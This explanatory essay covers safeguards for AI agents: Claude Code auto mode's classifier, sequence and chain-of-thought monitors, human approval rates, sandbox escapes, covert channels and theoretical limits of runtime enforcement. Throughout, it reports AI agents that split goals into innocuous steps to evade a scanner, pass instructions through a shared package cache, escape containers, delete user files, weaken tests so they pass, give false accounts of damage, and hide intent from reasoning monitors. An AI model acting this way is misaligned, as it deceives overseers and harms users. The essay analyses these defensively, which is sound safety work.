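A learned classifier can judge actions that no exact rule covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such classifier, a language model with written instructions about what to block. In auto mode, tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without review, as do actions the user has specifically permitted. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because developers can inspect them later in the project's version history. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project, and launching subagents (further agents that handle part of the task).

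So the classifier would not review an ordinary edit that weakened the failing date test. It would review the command that submits the work, but mainly to check whether the user authorised the submission, not whether the repair was good.

For each action, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls up to that point. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because a model about to delete something can also generate a convincing argument that the user would approve. It also removes the results of tool calls because an outsider's instructions would usually appear there. A separate check scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

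This leaves the classifier without some context. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, including everything made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

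The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and go ahead. For the small share that are flagged, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning at length before it answers. This second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing because only the final instruction differs. Each reviewed call still uses some extra tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge). Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for these extra tokens in August 2026.

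The instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by its real effect, however the command is worded, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. More than twenty default rules list what to block, including destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs and skipping the review of shared code. A short list of exceptions allows actions such as installing packages that the project already declares. One case from Anthropic's incident log shows why authorisation is the hard part. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else.

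When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is available.

Anthropic's figure of roughly 83% of overeager actions caught comes from 52 real cases in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate (the share of harmful actions a monitor lets through) could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

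In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) is not consent to overwrite the project's shared history. The miss rate was 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, where consent is rarely in doubt.

The 83% figure describes an earlier version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier now receives more context, such as whether the destination of some code is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It should never approve some actions, including sending secrets outside, even at the user's request. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with artificial examples before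 and after such changes, and the miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%.

### Monitoring the whole sequence

Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier tool calls but still evaluates one action at a time. OpenAI found this kind of check inadequate for a model that can work for days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked one attempt after detecting a credential. The model then pursued the same goal through steps that could each look acceptable, and the scanner could evaluate only the individual steps, not what they were leading to.

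OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the entire sequence as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or the system. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. It serves the same purpose as the state machine, but nobody has to list the forbidden sequences in advance. Because the monitor has more to read the longer the model works, it should cost more to run than a check on single actions, though OpenAI gives no figures for cost or delay.

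The evidence that the monitor works is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more than before. But OpenAI published no catch rate, and a model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay. OpenAI judged every missed case to be of low severity. In one of them, the monitor let through a command that would have ended every process the model was permitted to end on its machine. The outcome was minor because the command timed out first.

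### Reading the model's reasoning

The monitors described so far infer an agent's purpose from its actions. That purpose may be explicit in the agent's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Another model can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Because the reasoning comes first, the monitor can in principle stop the action. But the reasoning may be much longer than the command that follows, and the agent has to wait while the monitor reads it. A developer can avoid the delay by having the monitor read the reasoning after the agent acts, but then the monitor can only report misbehaviour, not prevent it.

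The method works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" during training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the models to hide their intent. Training a model against the monitor's findings can therefore make the monitor useless.

Auto mode's classifier checks the agent's actions without access to its reasoning. Anthropic regards this approach as complementary to monitoring the reasoning. Checking actions can catch a model that hides its intentions but does something forbidden, while reading the reasoning can catch a model whose actions look innocent.

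### Asking a person

With human approval, the user acts as the monitor. They usually see little more than the text of the proposed command, and the agent waits until they answer. This takes almost no computation, but the delay can range from seconds to a whole night, depending on whether anyone is at the keyboard.

Users have an advantage over any classifier because they know what they meant. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had consented to, which the user could have settled immediately. But users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. In a study it commissioned, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

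The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk. The study supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than approving commands out of habit, but it provides little evidence about how auto mode compares with an engineer closely reading one important command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

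### Blocking before and reporting after

A monitor that blocks actions must decide before they take effect, so the agent has to wait for each review. A monitor that only reports can check a log later without slowing the agent, but the harm may already be done. Reporting is good enough when someone can undo the action, which is why Claude Code can leave project edits to version control. It is much less useful for leaks, since nobody can recall data from a stranger's server. Anthropic adds that the log may not reveal an attack, because if hidden instructions have steered an agent into sending files through a permitted service, the log shows only an authorised request that succeeded. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return while the agent is working, and notes that a small, fast model can do this.

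Some monitors respond in ways that fall between allowing an action and blocking it. OpenAI's sequence monitor pauses a session that has already taken some steps. When a Claude Code subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did and, if it finds a problem, attaches a warning to the results without withholding them. A warning or an alert helps only if whoever receives it acts on it.

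*Kairos* proposes holding an action's outside effects in a staging area and releasing them once they pass a check. The agent can keep working meanwhile, and the monitor can decide with more information than it had when the agent proposed the action. If violations are rare, this is also more efficient than stopping for a decision every time. The monitor has to notify the agent when it blocks an effect, or the agent will continue as if, for example, a blocked email had been sent.

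*AgentBouncer* reduces the burden of blocking in another way. It uses a profile of known requests to decide ordinary cases and sends the rest to a language model, which checks whether the access is safe and necessary for the task. The monitor stores each decision and reuses it for the rest of the run, and it can extend an approval from one file to everything in that file's folder. This avoids many calls to the model, but a mistaken approval can then apply to a whole folder.

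### Where to set the threshold

Any monitor that makes judgements has a threshold, the degree of suspicion at which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions the monitor flags. In auto mode, for example, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

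Which setting is better depends on how common harmful actions are. In a made-up example, an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. By Anthropic's own figures, the full classifier catches 83% of harmful actions, or about 8 of the 10. It also flags 0.4% of harmless actions, a rate measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. That adds about 400 false alarms, so only about 2% of the roughly 408 alarms are real.

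In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Setting | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | About 9 | About 8,500 | 0.1% |
| Both stages | About 8 | About 400 | 2% |

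Using the first stage alone would catch one more harmful action, on average, but raise about 8,100 more false alarms. If there were 1,000 harmful actions instead of 10, the full classifier, with the same accuracy, would catch 830 of them and raise 396 false alarms, so about two alarms in three would be real. Overlooking how the share of real alarms depends on how common harmful actions are is called the base-rate fallacy. Sistla and colleagues expect this dependence to matter for their monitor too, because real attacks are rare and most of what it blocks in ordinary use will be harmless.

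It is tolerable for most alarms to be false if each false alarm causes little disruption. In auto mode, the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a false alarm. If every block ended the session instead, and false alarms occurred independently, a session of 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of being stopped by mistake. If every alarm went to a security team, its members would read about 50 reports for each real one, and they might well stop reading carefully before they reached it.

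The calculation also affects how to read companies' reports about their monitors. Gusto, a business software company, told Anthropic that the classifier had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is effective. It may be, but a classifier with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce the same figure if no session contained anything harmful and the average session had about 26 actions to review.

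## What can a sandbox not prevent?

A sandbox does not judge whether an action is harmful, so it avoids a monitor's mistakes of judgement, but even when it works as designed it cannot stop harmful actions that its rules permit. Harm can also occur because the sandbox has a fault, or because its designer overlooked something that two supposedly separate programs share. Isolation also makes it harder for a company to find out what an agent is doing.

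### Damage inside the permitted space

An agent that can change files can also ruin them. In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. By his account, reported in The Indian Express article *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then tried to rename a folder containing 15 years of family photos and deleted it instead. The photos were not in the trash, and disk recovery tools found nothing. Apple directed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he started using it to restore tens of thousands of files.

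If this one user's account is accurate, no boundary failed. Organising the desktop required access to it, and the photos were there. Asking for approval did not help because the question was about different files.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Overwriting made up 44% of these cases, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. The harm went beyond the project folder in 42% of cases, and a sandbox that confined the agent to that folder might have prevented much of it. In the rest, the harm stayed inside that folder, where a coding agent normally has permission to work. In the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

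These percentages show that agents do a lot of real damage inside the project folder, which a boundary around the folder doesn't prevent. Some agents deleted files they had been asked to archive. Others changed a test to make it pass instead of fixing the code. The percentages don't show how often agents do harm, since people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a mistake they undid in a few seconds.

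Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes such damage reversible. It holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent what each command changed so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so only the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

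Staging improves on a plain file boundary, but in the hardest cases it still depends on a person carefully reading a list of changes. It also can't undo a leak, so YoloFS has to ask the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### Harm through an approved connection

Putting a server on an allowlist approves every function it offers. A server that a program needs for one purpose may also accept file uploads from anyone with an account.

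Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic put them on its allowlist. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison noted that the security firm PromptArmor had shown that January how an attacker could get the agent to upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic later wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy had checked that the files were going to an approved destination, but not whose account would receive them.

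Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function it can reach at that address. Whoever approves a site should therefore consider what the agent can do there, as well as whether the site is reputable. If anyone can open an account on a reputable code-hosting site, a thief can use it to receive stolen files.

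Anthropic fixed the problem with another proxy, which accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that virtual machine. The proxy had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. The fix was possible because Anthropic controls both the agent's environment and the service it contacts. A company that allowlists someone else's service may have no way to tie each request to the right account.

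### Shared services and covert channels

Data can also leave a confined program by routes that people don't usually think of as connections. In his 1973 description of the confinement problem, Lampson divided these routes into three categories. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write something that another program can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. His example was the bill for the program's services, which could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. One example is the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which other programs can observe.

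Lampson pointed out that, according to information theory, a program can communicate reliably over even a very noisy covert channel, as long as its effect on the channel is not zero. A smaller effect only makes the leak slower.

Lampson proposed that a confined program should call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts not to leak. To block leaks through legitimate channels, such as the program's bill, and covert channels, such as its effect on the machine's performance, the customer would have to determine everything that went into them. The customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could disguise the program's effect on the machine by slowing the program down or generating meaningless disk activity. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that system designers could close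 storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

Lampson suggested limiting the rate of a leak instead, but how much this helps depends on the size of the secret. A leak of *n* bits through a channel that carries *C* bits per second takes *n*/*C* seconds. At one bit per second, a one-gigabyte database would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than five minutes. Slowing the channel therefore protects large collections of data much better than it protects keys and passwords, which is another reason to keep credentials out of the sandbox.

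In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package proxy, their only permitted route to the network, as a shared message board, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). Green writes in the same post that agents in separately isolated sandboxes could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did (quoted in Willison, 2026).

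Each of those sandboxes could have been sound on its own, but they all used the same service, which passed data between them. This is a storage channel in Lampson's classification. He considered such channels fairly easy to close once identified. He thought the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage a system provides, and a cache installed to supply software packages is easy to overlook.

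Green's larger concern is personal assistants. He argues that if email, Slack and shared documents play the role of the package cache, agents that different people run separately have what is needed for a worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself. He cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, though he wrote at the end of September that nobody had yet seen such an attack in the wild. Although a company can give each sandbox its own package cache, it can't sensibly give each assistant its own private email system, because assistants use email to reach other people.

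### Faults in the boundary

A sandbox has bugs, like any other software. In Anthropic's experience, the bugs that matter tend to be in the newest parts. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp it uses have been dependable in all three products, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed in the Cowork case.

New code can also apply a sound rule too late. Claude Code, for example, processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities of this kind. In the most direct one, opening a stranger's project could run commands the stranger had put in its settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

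Configuration files can remain a weakness after a sandbox starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that commands and tool servers defined in these files often run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit the files can influence what happens outside the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore treats blocking changes to configuration files as mandatory, wherever the files are stored.

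Faults can also arise where established components meet. In October 2026, Willison described a flaw that the firm Parameter Labs had found in ChatGPT, which displays interactive pages in a sandbox inside the user's browser. The flaw could have exposed a user's private data. It was in the web page around the sandbox and came partly from a mathematics library that OpenAI had not written. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

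Choosing established software is good advice, but the software also needs a track record as a security boundary. The package proxy that failed at OpenAI was Artifactory, an existing product for supplying software packages. OpenAI made it a security boundary by making it the agents' only way out, and according to Green, it had previously unreported flaws.

Even components designed for isolation now face a more capable attacker. In March 2026, models escaped from containers only through known misconfigurations or published flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which had concluded by September that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a model skilled at hacking. The two tests used different targets, so they don't measure a rate of progress. But they make it harder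 to rely on a component's past record, because that record mostly reflects how well it withstood human attackers.

### What isolation hides

Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine to isolate it from the user's computer. Anthropic's business customers found that this also prevents the computer's security software from monitoring the agent, because the whole virtual machine appears to that software as a single opaque process.

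Some companies must monitor every employee's computer to meet compliance obligations, and Anthropic acknowledges that logs retrieved afterwards are not the same as live monitoring. In the Cowork leak, for example, security software on the computer would have detected little more than a virtual machine sending data to Anthropic, which is what Cowork normally does.

An agent is a poor substitute for a monitor because it often doesn't admit the harm it has done. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of harm caused by agents. In the reports that showed the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but in 8% of the cases where the researchers could tell, the affected user never found out. Those cases were typically silent credential leaks reported by security researchers. The real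 share of unnoticed leaks is probably higher, because leaks that nobody notices don't get reported.

A company could put its monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that took control of the machine might be able to tamper with the monitor. If the company keeps the monitor outside, it needs an opening through which to observe the agent, and that opening is another place where the boundary can fail. Either way, whoever builds the sandbox has to provide monitoring that the company's existing tools used to supply.

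### Are these just badly built sandboxes?

Some security practitioners think the failures of 2026 were due more to flaws in particular sandboxes than to the limits of sandboxing itself. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, wrote in July that a freely available model from 2025, given suitable hacking tools, could have managed the kind of escape that had just happened at OpenAI. He thinks people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

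The chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, gives the most detailed version of this argument in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. He uses the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, which scores the strength of a sandbox's seven layers, including files, network and credentials, from 0 to 4 each.

| Score | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The confined program's own cooperation |
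| 2 | Software that the program cannot bypass from inside, but that an operator can reconfigure |
| 3 | The kernel, in a way that nobody can reverse once it is applied |
| 4 | The absence of the protected resource from the sandbox |

On this scale, the "advisory" network limit in OpenAI's first Windows prototype would score 1, while a credential that never enters the sandbox scores 4. The Coder executive estimates that the network boundary in OpenAI's failed evaluation scored 2 and that its handling of credentials scored 0 or 1. If he is right, OpenAI was testing a model's hacking abilities behind boundaries weaker than they needed to be.

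Other cases from 2026 support this view. Claude models broke into outside organisations during security tests because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about whether the test environment was connected to the internet. There was no network boundary for the models to defeat. The rogue agent at OpenAI also used sandboxes that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer said the company's own isolation had held.

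Firecracker, a virtual machine system designed for security, also held up better in testing, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post. The passage apparently comes from the Trail of Bits test. The agent froze the machine but could not escape, although the tester thought it might have escaped with more time.

James Mickens, director of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, has proposed a much stronger design with Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali. Their hypervisor, Guillotine, would have no network connection, enforce its limits in hardware and include fail-safes modelled on those of nuclear power plants (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

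This is a good argument for building better sandboxes, but outsiders can't confirm the diagnosis in the OpenAI case. The Coder executive tried to score all seven layers from public disclosures and mostly could not. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, and had published nothing about its file boundary or resource limits. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens calls the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic plausible but says the public cannot fully verify them. The claim that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome is therefore an educated guess.

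Bad configuration also has causes other than carelessness. Alderson, who had written in January about the problems of sandboxing agents, expected poorly configured sandboxes among ordinary users and was surprised to find escapes at leading AI companies. Even a correct configuration doesn't protect users who have to disable the sandbox to get their work done. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox did not fit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests or prevented a project from being built. The agent software then offered to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users were inclined to turn the sandbox off permanently.

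### What would a perfect boundary leave open?

A sandbox that enforced every rule exactly as written would have no faults in its boundary. It would also have no hidden channels, if the rules covered them and the owner accepted the loss of speed. But Davidov's agent would still have deleted the photos, because it had permission to change the desktop, and Cowork would still have sent the files to a stranger, because the rules allowed that destination.

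Of these cases, the Cowork leak can fairly be called a configuration error too, because the rule was too broad and Anthropic wrote a narrower one. But someone had to discover the problem before Anthropic could write that rule, and even a perfect boundary enforcing the old rule would have allowed the leak.

The reply works less well for the photos. The owner could have put them in a read-only folder, but then the agent couldn't have organised them. Backups or staged changes would have made the loss recoverable and been a better choice than a stricter boundary. An agent that weakens a test to make it pass presents the same difficulty, since maintaining code often involves editing tests.

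Even a perfect boundary would not guarantee a response to harm inside it. If an agent were destroying the files it had been given, someone would still need to find out promptly. The Coder executive acknowledges that the taxonomy scores whether a sandbox keeps logs but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. The taxonomy also has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting an agent down or replacing stolen credentials.

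A sandbox also cannot prevent harm from the agent's work itself, which has to leave the sandbox to be useful. NVIDIA's guidance excludes inaccurate or manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a March 2026 workshop of thirty experts, argues that the definition of a breach should include discriminatory outcomes, unsafe recommendations and manipulation, as well as explicit security violations. For example, an agent on a computer with no network connection could write a treatment plan containing a dangerous dose. If a doctor followed the plan, the patient would be harmed even though the agent never reached anything outside its sandbox.

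## What can a runtime monitor not catch?

A runtime monitor can catch some of the harm that a sandbox permits, such as an agent deleting files in a folder it is allowed to change. How much it catches depends largely on how well it recognises harmful actions. But even a monitor that makes no mistakes cannot enforce some rules, and in 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which ones.

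### Rules that watching cannot enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* considers mechanisms that watch a single run of a program and halt it when its next step would break a rule. These include firewalls, Anderson's reference monitor, and most operating system protections. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

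It follows that the monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Each run must comply or fail on its own, without comparison to other runs. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can put it right, because the program might stop at any moment. And a run that breaks the rule must do so at some definite step, not only after an infinite wait. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. In symbols, *G* is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks *G*, there is a step *i* such that

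σ[..*i*] followed by τ breaks *G*, for every continuation τ,

where σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of σ. In ordinary language, these are rules of the form "this never happens". "Never write outside the project folder" is one. The monitor can halt the agent at the step where it tries to write elsewhere, and nothing the agent might have done afterwards would have made that step acceptable.

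A runtime monitor cannot detect that a promise to do something eventually has been broken. In Schneider's example, a seller takes a customer's money and should then provide a service. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still deliver, so a monitor can never correctly report the promise as broken. The monitor can block the seller from doing anything except provide the service after taking the money, but a seller who does nothing still complies with that rule.

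Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because a run that misses the deadline breaks the promise at that moment. But a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If an agent has to warn an operator within ten minutes, time keeps passing after the agent is halted, so the monitor can report a missed warning but cannot prevent one. Schneider notes that a limit counted in program steps avoids this problem, since a halted program takes no more steps. Halting the agent then keeps it from breaking the rule, but the operator still doesn't get the warning.

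*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this reasoning to monitors that approve an AI agent's tool calls. Its example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The monitor has to allow or block each payment before it can observe whether a confirmation follows. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may block one that the agent would have confirmed. A monitor could enforce the rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, much as the staging area in *Kairos* holds back an action's effects, but this works only for actions that can wait.

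Rules about information flow fail the first of Schneider's conditions. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary list and later publishes a report. To determine whether the report reveals anything about the salaries, a monitor would have to compare it with what the agent would have published if the salaries had been different, but the monitor observes only one run.

Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule than the real one. The two-state monitor, which is almost the same as one that Schneider draws, blocks every network request after an agent reads a secret file, including harmless requests. Finer rules, such as Tether's labels on individual files, reduce these false alarms but cannot remove them all, because any rule that a monitor can enforce and that prevents every leak also blocks some harmless runs.

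The stricter rule also covers only the ways of sending data that its author has listed. Schneider warns that the author has to find every one, and that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, a rule against sending messages would have missed the messages that OpenAI's agents left in a shared package cache, unless its author had thought of the cache.

### Would it help to read the program first?

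Schneider left open how much more a mechanism could enforce if it could also analyse a program before running it. Pérez-Acle (2026) takes up a version of that question in a November preprint, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code alone, whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that, for three common kinds of rule, the two rulebooks can never be both complete and free of errors.

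A short program illustrates the difficulty. It checks even numbers above 2 in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, says that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Running the program for a million steps doesn't prove that the next step is safe, and proving the program safe would also prove the conjecture.

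Someone may prove Goldbach's conjecture one day, but no method works for every program like this. The obstacle is the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s. No procedure can confirm, for every computation that runs forever, that it will never stop. Unsafe programs are easier to identify, since running one for long enough exposes it.

The table combines Schneider's result with Pérez-Acle's.

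| Rule | Can a monitor that only watches and halts enforce it? | Can certificates expose every program that breaks it? | Can certificates clear every program that obeys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever secret the program receives | No | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No | No |

Confidentiality is hard to confirm or rule out because two outputs that match so far may differ later, and an output that seems to have stopped early may only be slow. A longer rulebook does not help either. For any rulebook that makes no mistakes, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook fails to certify.

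The proof assumes that the programming language can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, that the rules judge a program only by its visible behaviour, and that every verdict requires checkable evidence. Real systems have time limits, which make each question answerable because the gatekeeper can run the program until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle also proves that, for some programs, a check that is always right must take roughly as long as running them. A faster check must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

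Pérez-Acle's preprint explicitly does not claim that finite rules are impossible, that deployed agents fail, or that gatekeeping is hopeless. The theorem concerns the worst case, which was rare in simulations of 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps exposed every unsafe program that the simulation could classify. Programs that defeat a gatekeeper tend to be written for that purpose. This is reassuring about ordinary code, but less so if the model writing the code might be working against the gatekeeper.

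A gatekeeper can also use an incomplete list of safe programs, admitting only programs of a kind it can check, as long as that kind includes every program it must allow. The verifier for eBPF, a type of operating-system extension, works this way, so it rejects some safe programs.

Despite the theorem, a runtime monitor can enforce "never" rules, which reading the code cannot do. The monitor blocks a forbidden action when the program reaches it, so the program does not have to be analyzed in advance. Neither monitoring nor reading the code is enough for the other two kinds of rule. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before the program acts, because a finite record can prove that the program did this.

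### What a low miss rate hides

A monitor can't enforce even a "never" rule unless it recognises the forbidden step. Ray contrasts a daily limit on money transfers, which a program can check exactly, with a rule against emailing private data to strangers. Only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains private data, so the protection from the second rule depends on how often the judge is wrong, which is hard to measure.

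One reason is that attackers can try again. The success rates that Anthropic gives for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, describe the model's own resistance and not a separate monitor, but the arithmetic applies to any safeguard that sometimes fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

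1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this comes to 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, which seems odd at first because an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who doesn't.

Rounding could explain this. A true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed 5.4% of the time. The attempts may also not be independent, because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose attacks on one target in ten succeed 1% of the time and attacks on the rest never do. The average is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts would succeed against only 6.3% of the targets, because most of the extra attempts are made on targets where attacks never succeed.

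Figures for an earlier model suggest that this happens. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts in a Gray Swan test. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% after 10 and 99% after 100, and rounding cannot explain a gap that wide. The average is therefore a poor guide for a company deploying an agent. In the made-up example, a persistent attacker has no chance against most targets and a 63% chance against the weak ones, and the company may not know which kind it has.

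Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode, and none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. But those attacks were tuned against the older Opus 4.7. An attacker who could practise on the newer models and their monitor might have more success.

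Results also depend heavily on what the testers count as harmful. Auto mode's miss rate was 17% in Anthropic's own test, but BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test in which it let through 115 of 142 harmful actions, or 81%. The tasks were routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, and the testers varied how precisely the user's request named its target. Auto mode exempts some of the actions from review, so they never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that did. Another Claude model, with some human checking, decided which actions were harmful. What the user permitted is more open to dispute when the request is vague. A company can't infer from either test how often auto mode would fail on its own engineers' requests.

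Sistla and colleagues' comparison of Tether with auto mode is also limited because it used recordings of past agent runs. In live use, an agent will usually try something else when the monitor blocks its action, and a recording cannot show what that would have been. Ray proves that when blocking changes what an agent does next, data from runs without the monitor may not be enough to determine how well the monitor will perform.

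Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row, which limits how long an agent can keep trying, but a harmful action may still get through within three attempts. If the 17% miss rate applied independently to each attempt, at least one of the three would get through 43% of the time.

### Approval from the wrong person, or from nobody in particular

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, rising to 97% by August 2026. Most of these requests are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The variation in the rate is stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. In the study that planted a dangerous command among the prompts, testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about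 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

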